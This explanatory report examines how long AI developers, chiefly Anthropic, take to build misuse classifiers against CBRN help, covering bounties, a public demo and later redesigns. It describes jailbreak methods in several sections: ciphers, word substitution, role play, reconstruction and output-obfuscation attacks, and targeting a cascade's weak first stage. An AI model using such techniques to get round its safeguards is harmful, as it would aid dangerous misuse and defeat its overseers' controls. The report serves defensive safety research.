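# How long it takes to build AI misuse classifiers and jailbreak-resistant safeguards

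## What these safeguards are and when one counts as ready

A misuse safeguard is a measure that an AI developer puts around a model to stop people from getting help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The most important kind here is the misuse classifier, a separate model that scores users' requests and the guarded model's answers and blocks any that score too high. A company usually needs one when it tests a new large language model and finds that it could give real help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen. The classifier then has to be built before the company can release the model. How long that takes depends on what the classifier has to do and on what the company will accept as finished.

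Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In 2025, the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, required these protections, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It released the model with classifiers in place as a precaution while it was still determining whether they were required.

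### The layers of defence

The oldest layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. It needs no second model, but jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, easily defeat it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, reports that a Claude model with only refusal training blocked 14% of a large set of machine-made jailbreaks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's models, also finds such training too weak to prevent all misuse, and describes separate monitors on inputs and outputs as standard for the most advanced models. xAI lists the same layers in its safety framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that xAI does not tie its filters to any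 specific risk threshold.

An input classifier scores the user's request. An output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still producing it, so that the system can cut the answer off partway. Each can catch misuse that the other misses. A user can disguise a request so that it looks innocent, but the answer still has to contain usable instructions, which the output classifier can catch. To evade the output classifier, the user can try to have the model answer in a private code, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code. When a classifier fires, the system can refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. *Beyond Training* (2026), an inventory of controls that AI companies have in place, reports that Anthropic's documentation describes both responses.

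Account-level monitoring looks at a user's behaviour over a longer period. Anthropic also runs classifiers offline, on past conversations. These can be larger and more accurate than the live classifiers because no user is waiting for a reply, but they cannot stop an answer from reaching the user. They can reveal a jailbreak in use or an account that keeps probing the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends such an account, then bans it, and reports the worst cases to the police. The developer also checks customers' identities, because bans achieve little if users can quickly open new accounts.

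Vetted access is for legitimate users whose work a filter would obstruct. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need exactly the information that a biology classifier blocks. Anthropic checks such an organisation's legitimacy, security and record, then exempts it from certain classifiers. This lets the filter be stricter for everyone else. However, an attacker could steal an exempt customer's access key, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys.

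The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* adds a category called maintenance safeguards, which keep the other safeguards working over time. Examples include patching vulnerabilities and paying bounties to people who report jailbreaks. This work has no end date, so it is hard to include in an estimate of how long safeguards take to build.

### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than one leaked answer

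Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop sustained help to an attacker, not every harmful sentence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an attacker without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The classifiers often do block a question about the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, but the company writes that single, commonly available facts are not the target.

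To get through a long laboratory process with a guarded model's help, an attacker needs a universal jailbreak, which is a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain and yields detailed answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice who cannot check an answer has to be able to rely on it, and that each step of the process raises new questions that general knowledge cannot answer. One leaked answer helps with only one step, whereas a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards.

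They illustrate the point with a simple model. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A novice using an unguarded AI model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, so the chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. With safeguards, the novice gets a fully detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed answer, which works half the time, at the rest. The chance of success per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing falls to 0.77 to the power of 50, or about two in a million.

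That figure is not a reliable estimate because it treats the steps as independent, and Sharma and colleagues do not present it as one. A novice who fails at a step can ask again, which improves the odds. More importantly, a universal jailbreak makes the steps dependent. If one trick works at every step, the attacker's chance of success is back to 8%.

Anthropic concedes that a user might extract a good plan in one short session and carry it out without further help. The company thinks this is less likely than a long consultation, but says that it has no confident view and that its protection against such brief use is weaker. If brief use is the main danger, counting universal jailbreaks would be a poor measure of safety.

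### The stages of building

Work begins with defining the hazard. Experts have to identify which steps towards a weapon are hard and where a model's help would matter. For biological weapons, Anthropic consulted the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The result is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. A published example for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It also lists dozens of related but harmless topics, including the chemistry of cooking, soap and fireworks. Both lists are needed because without the harmless one, the classifier learns to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

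Next, the developers need training data, most of which Anthropic generates with language models. A version of the model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category in the constitution, and the category becomes the label. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model on all these examples, mixed with ordinary harmless queries.

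The next step is red teaming, in which paid or invited attackers look for weaknesses before real attackers do. They typically receive a set of forbidden questions and are paid according to how many they get the model to answer. Developers then use the findings to revise the constitution and the training data.

Developers use shadow deployment to learn how the classifier will treat ordinary customers, which they cannot learn from attackers. The classifier runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and developers count what it would have blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow deployment at Anthropic that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

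The developers must also choose the threshold, the score above which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of ordinary conversations of several turns. Developers keep tuning the system after release, as customers complain and new jailbreaks appear, and they repeat the data, training and testing steps for each fix.

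### The threshold trade-off

A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful conversations are so rare, the extra harmless conversations blocked far outnumber the extra harmful ones caught. In a hypothetical example, a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which ten are harmful, and its classifier catches nine of the ten. The table compares two false-positive rates (the share of harmless conversations that the classifier blocks).

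| False-positive rate (invented) | Harmless conversations blocked per day | Harmful conversations caught per day | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 9 | about 11,100 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 9 | about 1,110 |

A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and errs on only 1% of harmless conversations sounds excellent. It would still turn away a hundred thousand innocent users' conversations a day. Better detection hardly helps: if the classifier caught the tenth harmful conversation as well, the ratio in the first row would only fall from about 11,100 to 10,000. To reach one wrongful block per catch, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about one in a million. (The example holds the catch at nine in both rows. With a real classifier, a higher threshold would probably cost some catches too.)

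*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set for systems that monitor language models, gives the general formula for the share of flagged conversations that are harmful: πs / (πs + (1 − π)f). Here π is the share of all conversations that are harmful, s is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. In the first row of the table, this share is roughly 0.009%.

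Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. AUROC does not change when attacks become rarer, even though a larger share of the alerts are then false. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. At 0.1%, the paper's formula implies about 250. In *PhreshPhish* (2025), which covers filters for fraudulent websites, the precision of every model also fell as phishing pages became a smaller part of the mix.

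A ratio of 1,110 to one does not by itself make a classifier unfit, because a wrongful block may only delay a student by a minute, while the conversation that the classifier catches may be a step towards mass murder. A developer can also choose a safety margin, blocking requests that are probably harmless so as to miss fewer harmful ones, as Anthropic did with the cyber safeguards of its 2026 model Fable 5. But wrongful blocks disproportionately affect people whose legitimate work resembles the hazard. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on new attacks, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. That increase would barely change an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology.

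Serious attacks are easier to catch because they take many conversations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker needs thirty conversations and that a cautious threshold has a 50% chance of catching each one independently. The chance that all thirty get through is about one in a billion. A developer who expects long attacks can therefore set a threshold that misses many individual conversations in order to flag fewer harmless users. This doesn't work against a universal jailbreak, which gets all thirty conversations through together.

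### Three tests of readiness

A classifier is ready for release when it is robust enough, blocks few enough harmless requests and costs little enough to run, all at the same time.

Robustness is the hardest of the three to quantify. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring it by how much time attackers need. A red team tries to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent, then asks whether a novice would spend that long. Anthropic set no numerical target in 2025, referring instead to significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It did forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer. On this view, a safeguard can count as ready even if it is occasionally broken, as long as it can be repaired quickly.

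A classifier that resists jailbreaks can still fail the false-positive test. Anthropic's earliest prototype withstood its red teamers but refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chat service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of that work, says such a system might not be practical to deploy.

A classifier's compute use matters because it has to process every conversation to find the few that involve misuse. The successor to that prototype increased the compute needed for each answer by 23.7%, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the factors that limited its use. Delay also matters because users notice slow replies. One remedy is the linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute. It reads the internal activations of the guarded model, so no second model has to process the text.

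Improving a classifier on one test tends to worsen it on another. Larger classifiers, for example, are more robust but more expensive. These tradeoffs also make it hard to apply one version's test results to the next. Before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic pointed out that its production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target false-positive rate than the ones red teamers had attacked, so they might be less robust than the red-teaming results implied. A version that passes one test may come months before a version that passes all three.

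### Calendar time and hours of work

Lead time here means calendar time from the decision to guard against a hazard to a safeguard fit for release. Developers often publish hours of work instead, but similar totals can take very different amounts of calendar time. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype over two months. In February 2025 the company opened a later version to the public, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it in one week. These totals are estimates from usage logs, and for the first programme Sharma and colleagues give a range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Adding people shortens red teaming but not a month of shadow deployment.

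Retraining and evaluating a classifier take up the least time in repairing it after a new jailbreak. Anthropic reports that it can retrain the classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but that putting it into production sometimes takes days. The company says the whole repair takes one to ten days, or weeks to months if the attack exposes a fundamental weakness and requires a new technique.

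Published dates give only rough bounds on lead time. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to prepare the Opus 4 safeguards early. It released Opus 4 that May, so at most about three months passed between the decision and the release. But the classifier method already existed, and outsiders had attacked a prototype the year before, so the three months cover adapting a known method, not inventing one. The release date is also an imprecise end point, because companies release safeguards when they release models. A filter may have been ready weeks before the launch, or may have gone out with faults that its makers meant to fix later. Where a developer gives no starting date, the first public trace of the work is usually a bounty programme or a paper, and counting from there understates the lead time.

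## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Anthropic promised strong safeguards against misuse in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that tie the release of a model to tests of its dangerous abilities. Twenty months later, on 22 May 2025, it released a model with those safeguards, Claude Opus 4, which was protected by constitutional classifiers.

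| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Before the bounty | Outside testers attack early classifiers, which are prompted language models |
| 8 August 2024 | Anthropic announces a bounty for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard |
| Two months between September 2024 and January 2025 | Invited attackers take part in the bounty |
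| January 2025 | Anthropic's researchers publish the method and the bounty's results |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Anyone can attack a chemical-weapons version in a public demo |
| Until 18 May 2025 | Invited attackers test an updated version in a second bounty |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on |

Twenty months probably overstates the engineering time, since the policy came before there was a method to build. Anthropic had a prototype for outsiders to attack by August 2024 and released Opus 4 nine and a half months later. That interval leaves out the time it took to build the prototype.

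### A commitment before a method

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the policy as a promise to hold back any model that proves too risky until it has sufficient safeguards. Anthropic did not have such safeguards in 2023. It later wrote that almost anyone could easily use universal jailbreaks at the time, and that the policy had committed it to solving the technical problem of changing this. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic is expected to show through red teaming that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help, and to find and repair jailbreaks promptly.

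Anthropic's researchers first tried fine-tuning the main model on attacks that had succeeded. This training did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, so they turned to separate classifiers. They began with prompted classifiers, which are language models given written instructions for judging a conversation, and had outside organisations and individuals attack them. They then switched to fine-tuned classifiers, which let them fix a weakness by adding training examples and use a smaller, cheaper model. Sharma and colleagues give no dates for these steps, so any estimate of lead time that starts with the bounty leaves out the time Anthropic spent on approaches it abandoned.

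### How the classifiers learn

Language models write most of the training data from the constitution, and the developers then disguise the examples in various ways. They also combine disguises, so a single example may be both in another language and in the style of a known jailbreak.

The list of harmless topics, such as soap and cooking, also helps catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier with data generated from this list and one without, and found that the harmless data improved robustness by more than 40%. It probably helps because the developers set the threshold under a cap on wrongful blocks. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry makes fewer wrongful blocks, so the developers can set a stricter threshold before reaching the cap.

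Automated red teaming adds attacks that no person has written. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new attacks for forbidden questions from the synthetic data. For multi-turn attacks, the model first wrote a template and then filled it in. Poor attacks can make the classifier worse, so Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping only those that get a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

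The ordinary harmless queries that the developers mix in, called a benign pool, came from contractors and not from customers' conversations.

Each classifier starts as an existing language model. For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues chose a model that had not yet been trained to be helpful or to refuse requests. Refusal training already shapes what a model treats as harmful, so a model that has had it may flag any discussion of explosives, even though the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

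The input classifier receives the request with a description of the task, and gives its verdict by completing a sentence. The output classifier judges an answer while the guarded model is still writing it. Its extra layer, called a value head, produces a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system stops the answer when a score passes the threshold. In the researchers' tests, the sentence-completion design was more accurate for outputs too, but they chose the value head for outputs because it made answers easier to show to users as the model writes them.

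Training adjusts the output classifier to reduce a loss function, which for an answer of T tokens is:

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), with the sum running over k = 1, …, T

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_k is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p_k) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. It is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It discourages the model from overfitting the labels. Because the sum covers every token, the loss is lowest when the classifier recognises a harmful answer from its opening words.

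There are two natural ways to compute p_k from the value head's scores, which can be written s_1, s_2 and so on. One is to use the current score, s_k. The other is to use the highest score so far, which matches what happens in use, because the system cannot restart an answer that it has stopped. Sharma and colleagues blend the two:

p_k = (1 − ω)·s_k + ω·max(s_1, …, s_k)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three tokens of a harmless answer score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and that the threshold is 0.5. In use, the system would stop this answer at the second token. When ω is 0, the third token adds only −ln(0.9), or about 0.11, to the loss, because its own score is 0.1. When ω is 1, p_3 is 0.7, the highest score so far, and the third token adds −ln(0.3), or about 1.20. This trains the classifier to avoid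 even brief false alarms. Using the highest score from the beginning can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

A streaming classifier can also flag an answer after harmful text has already been released. To measure this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each answer flagged by the output classifier where the system would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful. A language model judged whether the text was harmful, so the figure depends on how well that model recognises harm.

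### The first bounty

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported the bounty on 8 August 2024, the day it was announced. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications until 16 August and said that the company would contact successful applicants in the autumn. The programme lasted two months and its results appeared in January 2025. It therefore began between about September and the end of November 2024.

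Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. A Claude model graded most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 were active participants, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. They knew how the defences were set up, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

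An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the average answer from an unguarded model. A language model measured detail by checking each answer against a list of points that answers from unguarded models usually contained. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at this standard, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, though the best attacker reached six by combining several reports. Results also varied widely by question, with over thirty reports containing an answer to the easiest and only four containing one to the hardest.

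Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty, but this result depends partly on Anthropic's threshold for success. The bounty required answers to all ten questions, although a universal jailbreak need not work on every question in a domain. A technique that answered eight or nine would have failed the test but still been worrying. However, the researchers found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Attackers phrased questions so vaguely that they sounded harmless, or asked for very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed points. The researchers read some of these answers and judged that they would not have enabled anyone to carry out the task.

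One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a fault in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, which had worked. That is reasonable in a study of the classifier, but an attacker can use the text regardless of which component failed. By May 2025, Anthropic had said it would treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. Red teaming therefore has to cover the whole system, and a developer cannot finish it before engineers have connected the classifier to the product.

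The estimate of the attackers' effort is rough. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods and counted each period in which a participant sent a query. They chose the length of the periods to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, and they warn that participants may have overstated their hours. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours for each active participant.

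The prototype's task was also much easier than a product's would be, because it could refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic. The bounty showed that classifiers could withstand skilled attackers for two months, but not that a classifier with a refusal rate low enough for customers could do the same.

### Cutting the refusals

Sharma and colleagues kept the basic method in the revised version but greatly expanded the list of harmless content, recalibrated the thresholds, and added training data and disguises. They built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype. They left the automated red teaming data out of the chemical-weapons version because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories.

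The researchers tested this version on machine-made attacks aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers also built a held-out set of 5,681 attacks with disguises absent from the classifiers' training data, including some designed to get past classifiers.

The version refused 0.38 percentage points more of the chat service's traffic than the model did by itself. That is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the sample was too small to distinguish the increase from zero statistically. At a service with ten million conversations a day, the same increase would mean 38,000 more refused conversations a day.

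The 0.38-point figure also applies only to the chemical-weapons constitution. When the researchers used the improved method with the constitution from the bounty, which covered CBRN weapons in general, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The prototype's 44% should be compared with this rate, which is about 25 times lower. The further drop to 0.38 points came with a narrower subject. A developer estimating a filter's false-positive rate therefore has to consider how much the filter covers as well as how good the method is.

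Averages over all traffic also understate the effect on chemists. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a graduate-level test. They blocked 3.4% of users' real chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness but cost more to run.

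The 23.7% of extra compute was less than the prompted classifiers needed in the same comparison. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% figure from Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, assuming an efficient set-up.

The revision seems to have taken months at most. The tests used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so no more than about four months passed between the first possible test and the paper's publication in January 2025. Some of the design work may have begun while the bounty was still running.

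### The public demo

The demo let anyone attack a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounty programmes, says in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the demo was meant to test and validate the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions in turn, and they could see whether an automated grader had passed each answer. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get passing answers to all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

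Sharma and colleagues report 339 participants and 3,700 hours for the demo, but those figures include only people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case, because that participant had to type in parts of the answer to the last question and adapt the jailbreak for some of the others. The most successful strategies included encoding text so that the output classifier could not read it, replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, and role play.

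The classifiers lasted two months in the bounty but less than a week in the demo. Part of the difference may come from the demo version's lower refusal rate, since a system that blocks less is easier to get past. But the demo also used different questions, had far more participants, and let them have their answers graded repeatedly, whereas bounty participants could usually resubmit only once. Nobody has run the two versions under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much robustness Anthropic gave up to reduce refusals.

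Hours per person suggest another explanation. Anthropic estimates that each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, and that they needed 50 on average. The average active participant in the bounty spent about 26. If a universal jailbreak takes one skilled person fifty hours, then thousands of hours divided among people who mostly stop after twenty or thirty may find nothing. The total is therefore a poor measure of how hard the attackers tried. (Some people in the bounty must have spent far more than the average, so this can explain only part of the difference.)

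Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to beat than a real deployment. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real deployment it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. Both points seem right, and they mean that the deployed product's safety depends on monitoring and repair as well as on the classifier.

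The company also notes that the successful answers were less detailed than those of an unguarded model. Its scores support this for seven of the eight questions. On the sixth, for example, the jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 points and the unguarded ones 9.6. The exception was the second question, where the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores do not measure how much more they could have extracted.

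### Activation with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic moved the method from research into production in the roughly three months between the end of the demo and the release of Opus 4. It reorganised the constitution into three groups: prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible uses. It also invited researchers to attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a second bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes the bounty as part of several months' work on the safeguards.

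The second bounty ended on 18 May, four days before the release. This bounty and other red teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that it had identified effective remedies for all of them, which does not necessarily mean it had deployed those remedies. The company allows one to ten days for an ordinary repair, so it may not have had time to deploy fixes for attacks reported in the final days.

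In automated tests, the version prepared for release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised attempts to ask 25 harmful biology questions. On successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, it scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood the first bounty. It blocked every example from an internal trial of planning an attack. It blocked only 65% and 72% of two public sets of hazardous biology questions, but the most dangerous material had been deliberately left out of those sets. As with the chemical-weapons version, these tests measure resistance only to known attacks.

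When Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two levels of protection it had used so far, its deployment safeguards were refusal training, live and offline classifiers, vetted exemptions, outside monitoring for jailbreaks and leaked keys, a continuing bounty and a plan for rapid repairs. ASL-3 also requires security measures against theft of the model. Eight days before activation, Anthropic had narrowed that requirement to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, but this did not affect the classifiers.

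Anthropic called the activation precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic said such evaluations take longer as a model approaches the threshold. It said it had prepared early because it wanted the protections ready before it might need them and expected to have to refine them in use. On the same day, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary level of protection.

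The safeguards were precautionary in that Anthropic was unsure what Opus 4 could do, but under its own policy it could not release the model without them until it had settled that question. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy requires the higher level both for models that reach the threshold and for models that the company has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. If Anthropic had waited for a clear finding of danger before starting work on the classifiers, it would have had to delay the model by however long they took to build. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

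Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate for the production classifiers, saying only that it had reduced false positives significantly since the research phase and expected them to affect a narrow range of traffic. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the production version passed the test that the prototype had failed.

### How quickly the method adapts to a new hazard

Sharma and colleagues present rapid adaptation as one of the method's main advantages. In principle, a developer who wants to guard against a new hazard writes a new constitution, and the same software generates the data and trains the classifier, so nobody has to collect examples by hand. The researchers say this also let them respond quickly to weaknesses they noticed during development.

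The researchers' demonstration is the chemical-weapons version, which supports only part of the claim. The pipeline already existed, and the earlier CBRN constitution already covered chemical weapons. The new constitution could also take much of its definition from treaty lists of controlled chemicals. Hazards without such lists may take experts much longer to define. The researchers did more than replace the constitution, since they also changed the base model, the amount of data and the disguises. They do not say how long the work took.

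When the paper appeared, the only evidence that the new classifiers worked came from automated tests. No single disguise got answers to all ten questions in those tests, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Within two weeks, a participant in the demo had found a universal jailbreak of a version focused on chemical weapons. The automated tests were useful for comparing versions, but they could not replace human attackers. Even if a developer retrains a classifier in a day, finding out how robust it is still takes weeks of red teaming.

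Anthropic also extended its production system to new hazards more slowly than the research suggests. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, said the new protections aimed to reduce risks including chemical and nuclear weapons. That is true of the ASL-3 standard, but at first the live classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was still evaluating whether to extend them to some other CBRN threats more than three months after it had let the public attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons. It may have considered biological weapons more urgent or wanted to avoid the extra refusals that a wider constitution brings. If refusals were the reason, faster training would not have helped much.

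## The redesign that cut cost and refusals, 2025 to January 2026

Anthropic first used a pair of constitutional classifiers, one to score the request and the other to score the answer. During 2025 the company moved to a single classifier that reads both together, and then made it much cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compares four systems from this redesign. Nearly all the figures on these systems come from Anthropic's own researchers.

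### What two separate filters missed

On a sample of prompts from participants in the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that about 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, 2% after they added an input classifier, and 0.5% after they also added an output classifier. Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that exploited the gap between the two classifiers.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text such as a computer program, and has the model put them back together. The input classifier never receives the request in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by giving chemicals the names of food flavourings. Anyone can follow the answer if they have the request, which the output classifier doesn't receive.

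These tricks give the attacker worse answers, because the model does worse at science while it decodes and disguises text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, on which guessing would score 25%. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, since the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could devise a third that impairs the model less. It is also unclear how much ability a model loses when the disguise depends on the request, because neither attack used that kind.

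### Reading the request and the answer together

An exchange classifier first scores the request alone. Then, as the guarded model writes its answer, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens alongside the request. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it. A request split into scattered pieces is also easier to catch, because the model's answer often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles a cipher, and the classifiers' training data already covered ciphers.

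Anthropic did not need a new training method for this, because its ordinary input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked when the researchers gave it the answer. The change therefore probably took little engineering, with most of the time spent finding the weakness and testing the replacement. It raised the cost of the safeguard by about 50%, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

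To compare the systems, the researchers ran bounties with eight CBRN questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old pair of classifiers in about 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in about 226,000. Four of the attacks on the pair got answers to all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

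Two vulnerabilities are too few to establish that the rate halved. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four on average, and two or fewer roughly one time in five.

### Screening with a cheaper model first

The next system was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Developers can set the small classifier's threshold low because it never refuses requests itself, so its false alarms use some compute but do not annoy customers. OpenAI also uses a two-tier monitor, but its first tier identifies the topic of a conversation, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

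Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already given a formula for the cost of such a system. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists their study under June 2025, between the two main papers. The formula is:

C = C₁ + f·C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages on one exchange, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. The formula leaves out harmful exchanges because they are so rare. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If C₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it.

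The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Rebuilding the larger classifier on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and using more efficient software cut the cost by a factor of three, and the cascade cut it by a further factor of about two. A developer who copied the design without a better small model would have saved much less.

A cascade also gives attackers a new target, the weak first model. If they can get it to rate an exchange as harmless, the exchange never reaches the stronger model.

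### Reusing the guarded model's own computations

The cascade still needed a separate language model to read all traffic, and that model now accounted for most of the cost. To avoid needing a separate model, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had trained detectors that reuse the guarded model's internal activations, which each of its layers produces and the system normally discards. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons, and tested them on newly disguised questions and on successful prompts from red teamers.

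One kind of detector was the linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe that averaged the activations over a whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, since the dangerous part of a long prompt may be a tiny fraction of it. A better version scored every token and kept a running average:

EMA_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·EMA_(t−1)

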